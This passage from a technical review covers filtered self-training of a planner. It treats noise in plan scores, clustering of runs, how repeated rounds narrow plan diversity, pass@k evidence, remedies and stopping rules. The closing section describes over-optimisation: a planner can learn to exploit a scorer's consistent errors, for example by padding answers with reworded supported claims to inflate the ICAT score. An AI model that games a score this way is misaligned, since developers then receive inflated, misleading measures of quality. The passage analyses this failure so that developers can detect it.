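Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the new agent can fall short of the cut-off:

g − J(π_new) ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

J(π_new) is the new agent's average reward, g is the cut-off and H is the number of steps. α is the smallest share of runs that reach the cut-off from any starting point, and ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual. If a plan counts as one step and 5 per cent of runs reach the cut-off for every question, the right-hand side is 22ε. When ε is zero, as in translation, the new agent's average reward is at least the cut-off. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about 4.5 per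 cent. An ICAT score probably changes at least slightly in most repeated runs, so the theorem guarantees nothing for Plan-and-Refine. A stricter filter lowers α, which weakens the bound further.

#### The same failure in trained agents

The tasks in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments are deterministic, so they don't test the effect of luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) test it in *You Can't Count on Luck*, using tasks that include a gambling game. In this game, one action always gives a reward of 1, while a second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. An agent that imitates the runs with a reward of 1 will choose the second action a third of the time and average −0.17.

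To fix this, they sort runs into clusters of similar behaviour and replace each run's reward with its cluster's average. Training on these averages instead of the rewards of single runs raised the agent's best average reward from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The highest possible average was 1.0 in all three games.

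#### When a gamble is worth taking

High-variance plans can be useful if the finished system produces several answers and picks the best. With two runs of a type B plan and a perfect picker, the average score is 0.51 × 1.0 + 0.49 × 0.4 = 0.71, just above type A. With four runs it is 0.86. A developer building such a system should score each plan by its best result over the number of runs the system will use.

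Retraining on the best-scoring plans only works if the plans themselves vary in quality. If the variation in scores comes from the scorer, a higher score doesn't mean a better plan.

### How much of a score is noise

*PlanDiv* (2026) measured the effects of plans and noise separately in robot control, starting from fixed situations and replacing either the plan or the random noise used to generate the robot's movements. Changing only the plan altered the outcome in 16.2 per cent of situations, while changing only the noise still altered it in 7.2 per cent.

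Noise can account for a larger share of the variation in agents that write text and code. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks under hundreds of configurations, varying factors such as its instructions, time limit and underlying model. About 54 per cent of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

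Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question and calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same question. An ICC of 0.5 means the two are equal, and 0.1 means the noise between runs has nine times the variance of the real differences between questions. ICC values ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where it answered only 6.6 per cent correctly.

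Neither study compares plans. Thirty-two plans from one planner for one question probably differ less in quality than questions or agent configurations do, so noise could account for a larger share of the differences in their scores than these figures suggest.

Some of the noise comes from the scorer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a language-model judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts about 86 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.0, while different judges agreed with each other 76 per cent of the time. Averaging several scores for the same answer, as mRAG does with five scoring runs, reduces the effect of a judge's disagreement with itself without running the executor again. But averaging can't show whether the executor would write an equally good answer next time, and it doesn't remove the scorer's consistent errors.

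A developer can measure the noise before choosing a filter. Running eight plans four times each for 50 questions takes 1,600 runs, about 2 per cent of the number in Plan-and-Refine. The average variance between runs of the same plan gives the noise variance, σ_n². The variance between plans, σ_p², is then

σ_p² ≈ (variance of the plans' four-run averages) − σ_n² / 4

The subtraction is necessary because an average of four runs still contains a quarter of the noise variance.

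### More plans or more runs

Running each plan several times gives a better estimate of its worth, but leaves fewer plans to choose from. If true worth and noise both follow bell curves, the average true gain of the kept plans is

gain = i · σ_p² / √(σ_p² + σ_n² / r)

where r is the number of runs per plan and i is the average advantage, in standard deviations, of the top-ranked plans among the number sampled. The table applies this to a budget of 32 runs, with the filter keeping two plans. The gains are in standard deviations of the plans' true worth.

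| Plans × runs per plan | No noise | Noise variance equal to plan variance | Three times larger | Nine times larger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 × 1 | 1.86 | 1.31 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 16 × 2 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 8 × 4 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 4 × 8 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

When the noise variance equals the plan variance, running 32 plans once each gives a gain of about 1.3, and running eight plans four times each gives about 1.0, so trying more plans helps more than measuring each one more precisely. When the noise variance is nine times the plan variance, the eight plans do slightly better, with a gain of 0.63 compared with 0.59. Running each plan twice is a good compromise. It beats single runs once the noise variance is above about 1.9 times the plan variance, and it is only slightly worse when there is less noise.

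These differences are modest, so a developer who knows nothing about the noise could reasonably run every plan once, as Salemi and colleagues do. But the formula assumes that all plans are equally noisy. The A and B plans differ in noise, and single runs do much worse on them than in the table.

With four plans of each type, four runs per plan and ties broken at random, about two-thirds of the kept plans are type A. The planner's average then rises from 0.64 to 0.66 instead of falling to 0.58.

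A developer could instead run every plan once and repeat only the most promising ones. For the same total of 32 runs, they could try 24 plans and then run the top four twice more. The final choice should use only the new scores, because the plans reached the second stage partly through lucky first scores. The repeat runs expose many lucky plans, but a reliable plan that misses the top four doesn't get another chance. With 12 plans of each type, four or more B plans score 1.0 about half the time, and when that happens no A plan gets a second run.

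#### Repeated runs in practice

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, trained a planner for household tasks and science experiments in text-based games. They sampled five plans per task and ran each one five times with Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7. A plan's score was its average result:

Q(p) = (1/N) · Σ_i r(u, e_i), with N = 5

where u is the task, e_i is the i-th run and r is the share of the task completed. For household tasks, r is only 0 or 1, so one run can't distinguish a plan that works 40 per cent of the time from one that works 80 per cent of the time. Five runs give six possible scores.

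With the trained planner, the executor's average reward rose from 35.3 to 53.6 across four test sets. Much of this gain may come from other parts of the method, since the planner first learned from plans that GPT-4o wrote from successful runs and people corrected. The researchers did not compare running each plan five times with running it once.

A capable executor may succeed despite a poor plan, so *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) runs two executors of different ability with and without each plan. When a filter ranks plans separately for each question, subtracting the no-plan score doesn't change the order, because that score is the same for every plan. The second executor is more useful than this baseline, since a plan that helps both executors is less likely to depend on how one particular model behaves.

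### Choosing a reliable strategy before a good run

Different runs sometimes follow the same strategy, so their scores can be averaged without extra runs. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, added this step to ReST so that the model would not train on lucky guesses.

Collaborative self-play trains a model by having several copies answer factual questions together. One copy, the asker, has no search tool but can consult two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search abstracts of medical papers. Each helper can search, give a confident answer, or give a guess marked as uncertain. The group's reward is the word overlap between its final answer and the correct one, minus a small penalty for each search.

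For each question, the filter works as follows:

1. Sample 32 runs of the whole conversation.
2. Group the runs by their sequence of actions, such as ask, search, answer, guess, answer. The wording doesn't matter.
3. Average the rewards in each group and choose the group with the highest average.
4. Skip the question unless that average is above 0.1.
5. Take the highest-scoring run in the chosen group and train the model on each of its turns.

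The grouping could matter because of the search penalty. In a simplified case with a penalty of 0.01, suppose that 20 runs guess and three are right, while 12 runs search and nine are right. A correct guess scores 1.00 and a correct answer after a search scores 0.99, so a filter that keeps only the best run would always keep a lucky guess. The average score is 0.15 for guessing and 0.74 for searching, so the grouped filter keeps a run that searched.

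The published algorithm has no minimum group size. A sequence that occurs once and happens to succeed has an average of 1.00 and would beat the 12 searches. A standard remedy is to pull small groups towards the question's overall average:

adjusted average = (n · group average + c · overall average) / (n + c)

where n is the number of runs in the group and c sets the strength of the adjustment. A suitable value for c is the noise variance divided by the variance between groups. With c = 4 and an overall average of 0.37, the single success counts as 0.50 and the group of 12 searches as 0.65.

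#### Results of collaborative self-play

Eisenstein and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for three rounds, then tested it as a single agent that could search, answer or guess. BioASQ contains medical questions, and PopQA contains questions about people, places and works, which Wikipedia usually covers.

| Search tool | Questions | Answer overlap before | Answer overlap after | Searches before | Searches after |
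|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical papers | BioASQ | 0.577 | 0.568 | 98% | 23% |
| Medical papers | PopQA | 0.112 | 0.235 | 98% | 19% |
| Wikipedia | BioASQ | 0.423 | 0.538 | 97% | 18% |
| Wikipedia | PopQA | 0.338 | 0.321 | 100% | 48% |

The untrained model searched almost every time, even with the wrong collection, and irrelevant results made its answers worse. After training, it searched far less. Its scores rose substantially where the tool did not suit the questions and fell slightly where it did. On EntityQuestions, a test about less familiar subjects that was not part of the training, the model with the Wikipedia tool searched too little, and its score fell from 0.521 to 0.434.

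The experiment shows that a filter with grouping can work over several rounds, but not how much the grouping contributed, because the researchers didn't train a version without it. Pilot experiments with a threshold of 0.5, and with 24 or 100 runs per question, gave broadly similar results, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the exact settings.

### Grouping plans written in free text

Collaborative self-play has only a few possible actions, so many of its runs follow the same sequence. Thirty-two free-text plans will rarely be identical, so a developer needs something other than exact matching to decide which ones count as the same strategy.

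An embedding model can turn each plan's aspects and queries into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm can then sort the 32 plans into perhaps eight groups. For the question about switching schools, one group might concentrate on emotions and friendships, and another might add economics and ethics. The filter would keep the two best-scoring plans from the group with the best adjusted average. A developer who wants more variety could instead keep one plan from each of the best two groups.

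Grouping uses scores that the developer already has. In the A and B example, if the clustering separated the two types perfectly, each group average would cover 16 runs. Type B's average would then beat type A's only about 3 per cent of the time and tie with it another 5 per cent.

The groups must reflect what the planner chose and not what happened afterwards. Paster and colleagues enforce this by training their clusters to help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's random responses. For a planner, the text of the plan is safe to group by. The documents it retrieves are also safe if the search engine and collection are fixed, because the same query then always returns the same documents. The final answer is unsafe because grouping by it would put the lucky runs together and give them a high average.

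Very small groups contain too few runs for averaging to remove much noise, while very large ones mix good plans with bad. Plans that look alike can also perform differently, for instance if a small change in wording makes a query return no results.

To check a group, the developer can run one plan repeatedly and compare the variation in its scores with the variation across the group. If the group's scores vary much more, its plans differ in quality and the developer should divide it further. If the variation is about the same, the developer can't tell the plans apart by score, and picking the top scorer only rewards luck, so the developer can choose from the group at random.

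## How repeated rounds narrow the plans, and what prevents it

Grouping and repeated runs improve what a single round selects. The second round filters plans from a planner that the first round has already changed, so the effects of the two filters multiply.

### The ideal case

Suppose the scores are exact and the retrained planner reproduces the kept plans in their original proportions. After one round with kept fraction q, the planner writes only the top q of the base model's plans, each 1/q times as often as before. The second filter keeps the top q of those, which are the top q² of the base model's plans. After R rounds,

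π_R(p | x) = π₀(p | x) / q^R if p is in the top q^R of the base model's plans for x, and 0 otherwise

Here π₀ is the base model and π_R is the planner after R rounds. The table shows what share of the base model's plans remains.

| Rounds | Keeping 50% each time | Keeping 20% | Keeping 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 8,000 |

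Each round that keeps a fraction q of the plans adds log(1/q) to the KL divergence from the base model, so three rounds that each keep 5 per cent bring it to 9.0 nats. Two rounds that each keep 22 per cent leave the same plans as one round that keeps 5 per cent.

This concentration also makes repeated rounds attractive. A developer would need about 8,000 samples per question to find one plan from the base model's top 1 in 8,000. In the ideal case, the planner writes only such plans after three rounds. A real planner can't learn this from a single question, because 32 samples from the base model have only a 0.4 per cent chance of including such a plan. It has to learn from many questions what good plans have in common.

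### How real rounds differ

With a finite sample, a plan passes by scoring higher than others in its batch, so the cut-off varies between batches. The best two of 32 plans rank, on average, 4.5 per cent from the top of what the planner can write. If the cut-off were fixed at exactly the top two in 32 of what the planner can write, the passing plans would rank 3.1 per cent from the top on average.

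Ties can stop the narrowing. If 10 per cent of plans share the highest possible score and the filter keeps all of them, the planner never narrows beyond that 10 per cent. Pass-or-fail scoring is the extreme case, because if each plan always gets the same result, the first round removes the failures and later rounds keep everything. A percentile threshold on graded scores has no such end point and discards 95 per cent of plans in the next round even if all of them are excellent.

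Generalisation both preserves and narrows the variety of plans. The planner doesn't memorise its training plans exactly, so it continues to write different ones. But it also applies patterns learned on one question to another, so a style of plan that scores best on most questions can become common on the few where it scores badly.

Small samples can also reduce variety when no plan is better than another. Suppose several strategies are equally good, the filter keeps m plans per question at random, and the planner copies those plans exactly. The chance that two new plans for the same question use different strategies is then, on average,

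(1 − 1/m) × the chance in the previous round

With two plans per question, the chance halves each round, so after three rounds it is an eighth of its original value. With ten plans, it is still 73 per cent. A planner that learns from thousands of questions should lose variety more slowly, but the formula shows why very small training sets are risky.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* for a simple case where a model chooses among several equally good actions and one bad one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model (a KL penalty), the standard algorithms REINFORCE and GRPO eventually settle on one good action. The first good action to get ahead by chance is chosen more often, so training rewards it more often. With the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good actions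 in their original proportions, but it doesn't make the rare ones any more common.

Restarting from the base model each round doesn't undo the narrowing, because the new training plans still come from the latest planner. The starting weights make no difference in the ideal case, but a short training run leaves some of the base model's behavior in place, so restarting can slow the narrowing.

### Three kinds of narrowing

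A planner may produce fewer distinct plans for each question, so that its 32 samples are nearly identical. The next filter then has little to select from, and a system that samples several plans, such as the full Plan-and-Refine, wastes compute on near-duplicates.

A planner may also use the same template for every question, such as dividing each subject into emotional, social, economic, educational and ethical aspects, much as Plan 2 did for switching schools. The 32 plans for a question could still differ in wording and order, so checking one question at a time might miss the repeated template.

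The planner may lose rare plans that hard questions need, even while the average variety of its plans hardly changes. Suppose a question requires an unusual search that the base model includes in one of every 100 plans. A batch of 32 plans will not contain that search 72 per cent of the time, and the filter will then keep two ordinary plans. Training on them makes the unusual search rarer.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, can reveal this last kind of loss. If a model solves question x with probability ρ_x per attempt, then

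pass@k(x) = 1 − (1 − ρ_x)^k

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@8, as this invented example with two questions shows.

| | Question 1, per attempt | Question 2, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
| After training | 95% | 15% | 55% | 86.4% |

Training made the model more consistent on both questions, but on the second it is now consistently wrong. Dang and colleagues express this as an upper limit:

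average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average error rate)² + variance of ρ_x]^(k/2)

The limit rises with accuracy and falls as the gap between questions widens. For graded scores, the counterpart of pass@k is best-of-k, the highest score among k samples.

### Evidence that the range of solutions survives

ReST-EM gives the most encouraging result. Singh and colleagues found that the fine-tuned PaLM 2-L had higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested, usually with the largest gap at k = 1. They also took the most common answer from 64 solutions to each MATH problem, which was correct 48.82 per cent of the time after training and 44.02 per cent before.

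The researchers sorted the MATH problems into four groups by the base model's success rate. The average rose in every group, including the problems that the base model solved less than a quarter of the time. The largest gains came on medium and hard problems, so the model was not just becoming more reliable on easy ones.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models. Pass@5 and pass@10 generally rose when pass@1 did, and where they fell, pass@1 tended to fall as well. This is evidence against an inevitable trade-off between success on one attempt and success over several, though 10 attempts may be too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions.

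### Evidence that it shrinks

Dang and colleagues tracked pass@k during fine-tuning on 30,000 mathematics examples. With Gemma 2 and a small Qwen model, pass@1 kept rising through ten passes over the data, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. They also sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem and found that the answers, arithmetic and meaning of the text varied less as training went on. The training examples came from MetaMathQA, not from the models themselves, so this is evidence about fine-tuning in general. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored the lost pass@k.

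Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, sampled 50 answers per problem, trained models on the correct ones and repeated this for up to five rounds. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 7 points at its best, but its solutions, both correct and wrong, became less varied in wording, meaning and equations.

Wu and colleagues then gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each problem that a later model had solved and it had not. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that later rounds mostly made the model better at choosing answers it could already produce. The evidence is weaker for CommonsenseQA, because 64 guesses at a multiple-choice question will nearly always include the right answer. Training on GSM8K also widened the gap between easy and hard problems on a separate algebra test.

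Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, measured results with both small and large numbers of attempts. The model saw two examples and had to write a short program that transforms text, which an exact checker then tested on further examples. The starting model, a version of Qwen3-4B, had already been trained on short programs. It then went through two rounds of STaR, each with fresh tasks. The hard test set allowed longer programs than those in training.

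| Model | Easy tasks, 8 attempts | Easy tasks, 64 attempts | Hard tasks, 8 attempts | Hard tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model was ahead at 8 attempts and behind at 64. The second result held in all four repetitions of the training, on both test sets. Over the same two rounds, the number of distinct correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so a developer who checked only the variety of that data would have seen an improvement.

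Self-distillation, a related method, narrowed outputs for a different reason. A copy of the model is given one correct answer and uses it to guide the model's other answers, token by token. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compared it with GRPO on science questions. With Qwen3-8B, self-distillation scored higher than GRPO on pass@1 (72.7 against 71.9 per cent) but lower on pass@16 (78.7 against 83.6 per cent). The correct answer given to the copy is usually a common one, so training favours answers that resemble it over equally correct but unusual ones. Filtering doesn't have this particular bias, and the comparison is with GRPO rather than the base model.

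Training can also damage average performance. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with REINFORCE. In one long run, pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 per cent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The data and objective stayed the same, so a change of task can't explain the fall. REINFORCE updates the model continually, so a loop of separate fine-tuning runs may fail more slowly.

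#### Loops without a good filter

Repeated training does worse without a filter. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), four programming models were trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered code, and by the fifth round all four scored close to zero on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026), Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues continued pre-training OLMo-2 models on text the models had written. Simple repetition improved neither text prediction nor task results at any model size. The researchers attribute successful self-improvement to the outside knowledge that people build into the procedure, including the filter.

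The filter also has to be accurate. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied self-play, in which a model writes problems and then learns to solve them. A strict filter on the problems prevented collapse under every reward tested, but collapse returned when the checker became noisy enough.

### What could reconcile the results

The number of attempts explains part of the disagreement. Strozzi's trained model won at 8 attempts, and the loss appeared only at 64. A study that stops at 10 attempts could miss a similar loss.

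The starting model probably matters too. ReST-EM started from a pre-trained model that had not yet specialised in the task, so the first rounds could improve both its usual solutions and its rare ones. Strozzi's starting model had already learned the task. Dang and colleagues saw pass@k rise early in fine-tuning and fall later, so studies that start or stop at different points in fine-tuning could reach opposite conclusions.

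The procedures also differ. Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model each round, capped the solutions per problem and ended training when validation results stopped improving. Wu and colleagues continued from the latest model and describe no cap. PaLM 2-L was also much larger than the models in the other experiments. No study varied all of these factors separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

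Less variety is not always a loss, because a model that can solve a problem in ten ways may lose nothing useful when it drops eight of them. Wu and colleagues measured how varied the solutions were, but did not test whether later models solved fewer problems when given many attempts.

None of these experiments trained a separate planner. Most used pass-or-fail scores, whereas a percentile threshold keeps only the highest-scoring plans, which is a reason to expect stronger narrowing in planners. Narrowing matters more if the finished system samples 16 plans per question, because the extra samples become less useful as the plans become more alike. If the system writes only one plan per question, its typical plan needs to be good, and variety matters mainly as material for the next round of training.

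#### The closest case to a planner

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) trained a model to plan the next 200 or so words of a story. They scored each plan by the percentage by which it reduced the perplexity of the real passage, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the text. Like a downstream score, this measures a plan by its effect on a later step.

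After one round, training on good plans from ordinary sampling did not improve the model's basic ability. Training on plans that took deliberately different approaches made high-quality plans significantly more likely. To get these varied plans, the researchers first asked the model for several approaches, either as a simple list or as a tree of decisions, then sampled a plan for each approach by giving it to the model as a hidden instruction.

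They tested the same idea on programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table gives the results on test problems of this difficulty.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 0.5% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem, correct ones only | 0.7% | 4.9% | 19.8% |
| 64 ordinary samples per problem, correct ones only | 1.0% | 6.3% | 21.5% |
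| 4 samples from a list of approaches, correct ones only | 4.1% | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| 4 samples from a list of approaches, wrong ones only | 3.3% | 12.5% | 29.1% |

Ordinary self-training raised pass@1 slightly and left pass@64 unchanged or a little lower. Training on solutions sampled by asking for different approaches raised both, even when all of those solutions were wrong. The amount of data may explain some of the gap. At a success rate near 0.5 per cent, four ordinary samples for each of the 1,833 training problems would yield only about 40 correct solutions. But 64 samples per problem should have yielded about 600, and training on those helped much less than training on the varied approaches.

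### What to measure in each round

A developer can detect narrowing by testing every planner on the same validation questions, with the same temperature and a frozen executor. Sampling 32 plans for each of Plan-and-Refine's 243 validation questions would take 7,776 executor runs, about 11 per cent of the number needed for one round of training.

#### Distinct aspects and documents

Thirty-two plans for one question, with five aspects each, contain 160 aspects. An embedding model can group aspects with nearly the same meaning, and the number of groups measures how varied the plans are. The grouping rule must stay the same in every round.

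Differences in wording can make this number misleading. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found this in R-Zero, a self-play system in which one model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. R-Zero penalises problems that share too many words with others in the same batch. This penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety, but the problems increasingly required the same reasoning as others in the same or earlier rounds. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can have the same solution as one about cars and wheels.

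Their remedy was to translate each problem into a short program that solves it, with neutral names for the objects, and compare the programs. Plans can similarly be compared by the documents they retrieve. If two differently worded queries find the same eight documents, the difference in wording has little effect on the answer. Counting the distinct documents retrieved across all 32 plans takes almost no extra computation, because the system has already run the searches. The maximum is 1,280, or 40 per plan.

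Other common measures have similar weaknesses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that a measure of distinct words stayed level or rose while variety in meaning fell. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that, on science questions, the self-distilled model had higher token entropy than the GRPO model but lower pass@16. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The training score is not enough either, because *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) shows that rewards can rise steadily while the complexity of the generated problems becomes unstable.

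#### Best-of-k

The 32 scores for a question are enough to estimate best-of-k for any smaller k. With n scores in ascending order, s₁ to s_n,

best-of-k = Σ_{i=k}^{n} [C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k)] · s_i

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. At k = 1 this is the average score, and at k = n it is the highest score. If the average rises from round to round while best-of-32 falls, the planner is losing good but rare plans.

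Noise can hide this loss. If a planner wrote the same plan 32 times, random differences between the answers would still make the best score higher than the average. The developer can run each question's best plan once more and record the new score. For 243 questions, this adds only 243 runs.

#### Similarity across questions

To detect a shared template, the developer can take one plan per question, remove words that also appear in the question, and compare the plans across questions. A rise in their average similarity after retraining suggests a template is forming. The developer can also list the most common aspect titles, which is easier to interpret. If "ethical considerations" appears in 15 per cent of the base model's plans and 70 per cent after two rounds, reading a few of the answers should show whether the item is useful.

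Some loss of variety comes from a mistake in setting random seeds. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one case to vLLM, a program for running language models. When a batch had one fixed seed, vLLM gave every request the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeated those draws in each round. Training made the winning phrases more likely, so they appeared even more often in the next round. Changing the seed each round kept the share of distinct four-word sequences near its starting value of 98 per cent for three rounds. The problem is easier to prevent than to reverse. After three rounds with the repeated seed, one phrase still opened 46 per cent of a model's samples, even when each request had its own seed.

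### Remedies

#### Looser thresholds and more plans per question

The simplest way to slow the narrowing is to keep a larger fraction of plans in later rounds. Keeping 5, then 20, then 50 per cent leaves 1 in 200 of the base model's plans in the ideal case, compared with 1 in 8,000 after three rounds at 5 per cent. With the looser thresholds, most of the selection happens in the first round, when the plans differ most. B-STaR changes its threshold only slightly after the first round, so it doesn't test a much looser one.

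A percentile threshold set for each question already limits how many plans are kept per question, so a cap would add little unless many plans tie. Singh and colleagues did not compare results with and without their cap.

#### Keeping several strategies

Keeping the best plan from each of several groups prevents slight variations on one strategy from filling the training set. Only groups that reach a minimum average score should contribute a plan, or the planner will also learn to write varied but poor plans.

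The evidence for this comes from related methods. Gurung and colleagues created variety during sampling, before the filter. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), training board-game models on several optimal moves for each position partly prevented the loss of variety, and performance stayed comparable. It may be best to combine the two for a planner, by asking for different approaches before sampling and then keeping more than one of them. Asking for a list of approaches adds only one call per question, which is little compute compared with 32 executor runs.

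#### Mixing in the original model

In place of the human translations that ReST retains, a developer can save plans from the base model. If a share λ of each round's training plans comes from the unfiltered base model and the planner fits the mixture exactly, then

π_R(p | x) ≥ λ · π₀(p | x)

for any number of rounds. With λ = 0.2, a plan that the base model wrote once in 100 attempts would never become rarer than once in 500. The price is that a fifth of the plans are no better than before training. Saving plans that passed the first filter would cost less quality, but would protect only those plans.

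Li, He and colleagues used a similar mixture when training their solver, with 30 per cent of the problems coming from earlier rounds. They also penalised new problems that resembled old ones. With Qwen3-4B-Base, their method averaged 50.7 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds, compared with 49.1 per cent for R-Zero. The 1.6-point difference reflects the whole method, not just the mixture. After five rounds, their average rose to 52.6 per cent.

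Averaging model weights requires no saved plans. Dang and colleagues took the average of an early and a late version of a fine-tuned model:

w = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late

On mathematics problems, averaging the weights of an early and a late model recovered almost all the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. Raising the late model's temperature made its answers more varied but less accurate, and its pass@k never matched the averaged model's. A developer could average the weights of the first-round planner and the latest one with very little compute, then test the result on the validation questions. The evidence comes from fine-tuning on fixed data, so the benefit over several rounds of self-training is less certain.

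#### Fresh questions

Using new questions in each round makes the planner less likely to memorise plans for particular questions, but the filter still pushes it towards a narrower range of plans. Strozzi used new tasks every round, and the trained model still fell behind at 64 attempts.

New questions are easy to add because the Plan-and-Refine method needs no reference answers. Collecting more would be better than dividing the existing 2,183 among three rounds, which would leave only about 730 for each. The new questions should include unusual subjects, since a planner trained on few hard questions can't learn which plans they need.

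#### Novelty rewards

*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) addresses collapse in self-play by rewarding new problems. A detector learns to recognise problems from earlier rounds, and the model that writes problems loses reward for repeating them. This method allowed mathematics and programming models to improve for more rounds.

The method doesn't transfer directly to planners, because a planner should repeat a good plan when the same question returns, whereas a model that writes training problems should avoid old ones. Rewarding a planner for novelty across rounds could push it towards worse plans. It is safer to compare a plan only with others for the same question in the same round. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did something similar in a graph path-finding task, giving extra reward to answers whose route shared nothing with the other sampled routes. The model explored more routes and did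 better on graphs where some of the usual ones were blocked.

### When to stop

Gains usually shrink after the first round. In Strozzi's four training runs, pass@8 on easy tasks rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. Wu and colleagues saw accuracy level off or fall slightly after four or five rounds.

Gains from later rounds may be too small to measure. Plan-and-Refine's first round added 0.0276 to the ICAT score. If the second round added a quarter as much, the gain would be about 0.007. With 243 validation questions and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the change per question, the standard error is 0.0064, so a gain of 0.007 could easily be chance. That gain would equal two standard errors with about 800 questions.

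Checking only at the end of each round can also be too late. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B in ten stages of 20 steps, and performance typically fell around step 17. Continuing from the best version in each stage, and shortening the next stage to match, gave a final pass@1 of 22.2 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for ordinary training. Results still varied widely between runs.

A practical rule for a planner would be:

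1. Before the first round, measure the base model's single-plan score and its best-of-k on validation questions that never enter training.
2. During each round, test the planner at regular intervals and keep the best version.
3. Accept the new planner only if its single-plan score beats the last accepted planner's by at least two standard errors.
4. Also require that best-of-k has not fallen by more than two standard errors, with k equal to the number of plans the finished system will sample.
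5. Run another round only if best-of-32 has held up too, since the next filter can choose only from what the planner still writes.
6. If a new planner fails step 3 or 4, discard it, stop, and use the last accepted one. If it fails only step 5, use it but stop there.

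## Plans that raise the score without improving the answer

The stopping rule above works only if a higher validation score means a better answer. The filter keeps high-scoring plans, including those the scorer overrates. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the score after real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

### Errors that repeat

If a plan scored well by luck, running it again will usually show this, because a lucky run seldom repeats. Rerunning doesn't reveal a scorer's consistent errors, since they recur in every run, and the planner can learn to write plans that cause them.

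ICAT's formula has at least one weakness of this kind, because repeating supported claims can raise the score. The earlier answer has 20 claims, 12 of them supported, covers 7 of 10 aspects and scores 0.65. If it repeated its 12 supported claims in different words and the scorer counted the repeats as new claims, factuality would rise from 12/20 to 24/32 and the ICAT score would rise to 0.72, though the reader would learn nothing more. A planner could cause this repetition by listing overlapping aspects, which would lead the answering model to make the same points under two headings.

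Write a plan's average score as v + b, where v is the real quality of its answers and b is the scorer's consistent error. If v and b are independent and follow bell curves, the filter raises them by

gain in v = i · σ_v² / √(σ_v² + σ_b²)

gain in b = i · σ_b² / √(σ_v² + σ_b²)

where i is again the average advantage of the kept plans in standard deviations. If the two variances are equal, only half of the rise in score is real. Repeated runs reduce noise but leave σ_b² unchanged. After several rounds the remaining plans may be about equally good, and selection then acts mostly on b. Quality falls if the features that raise b also make the answer worse, as padding does.

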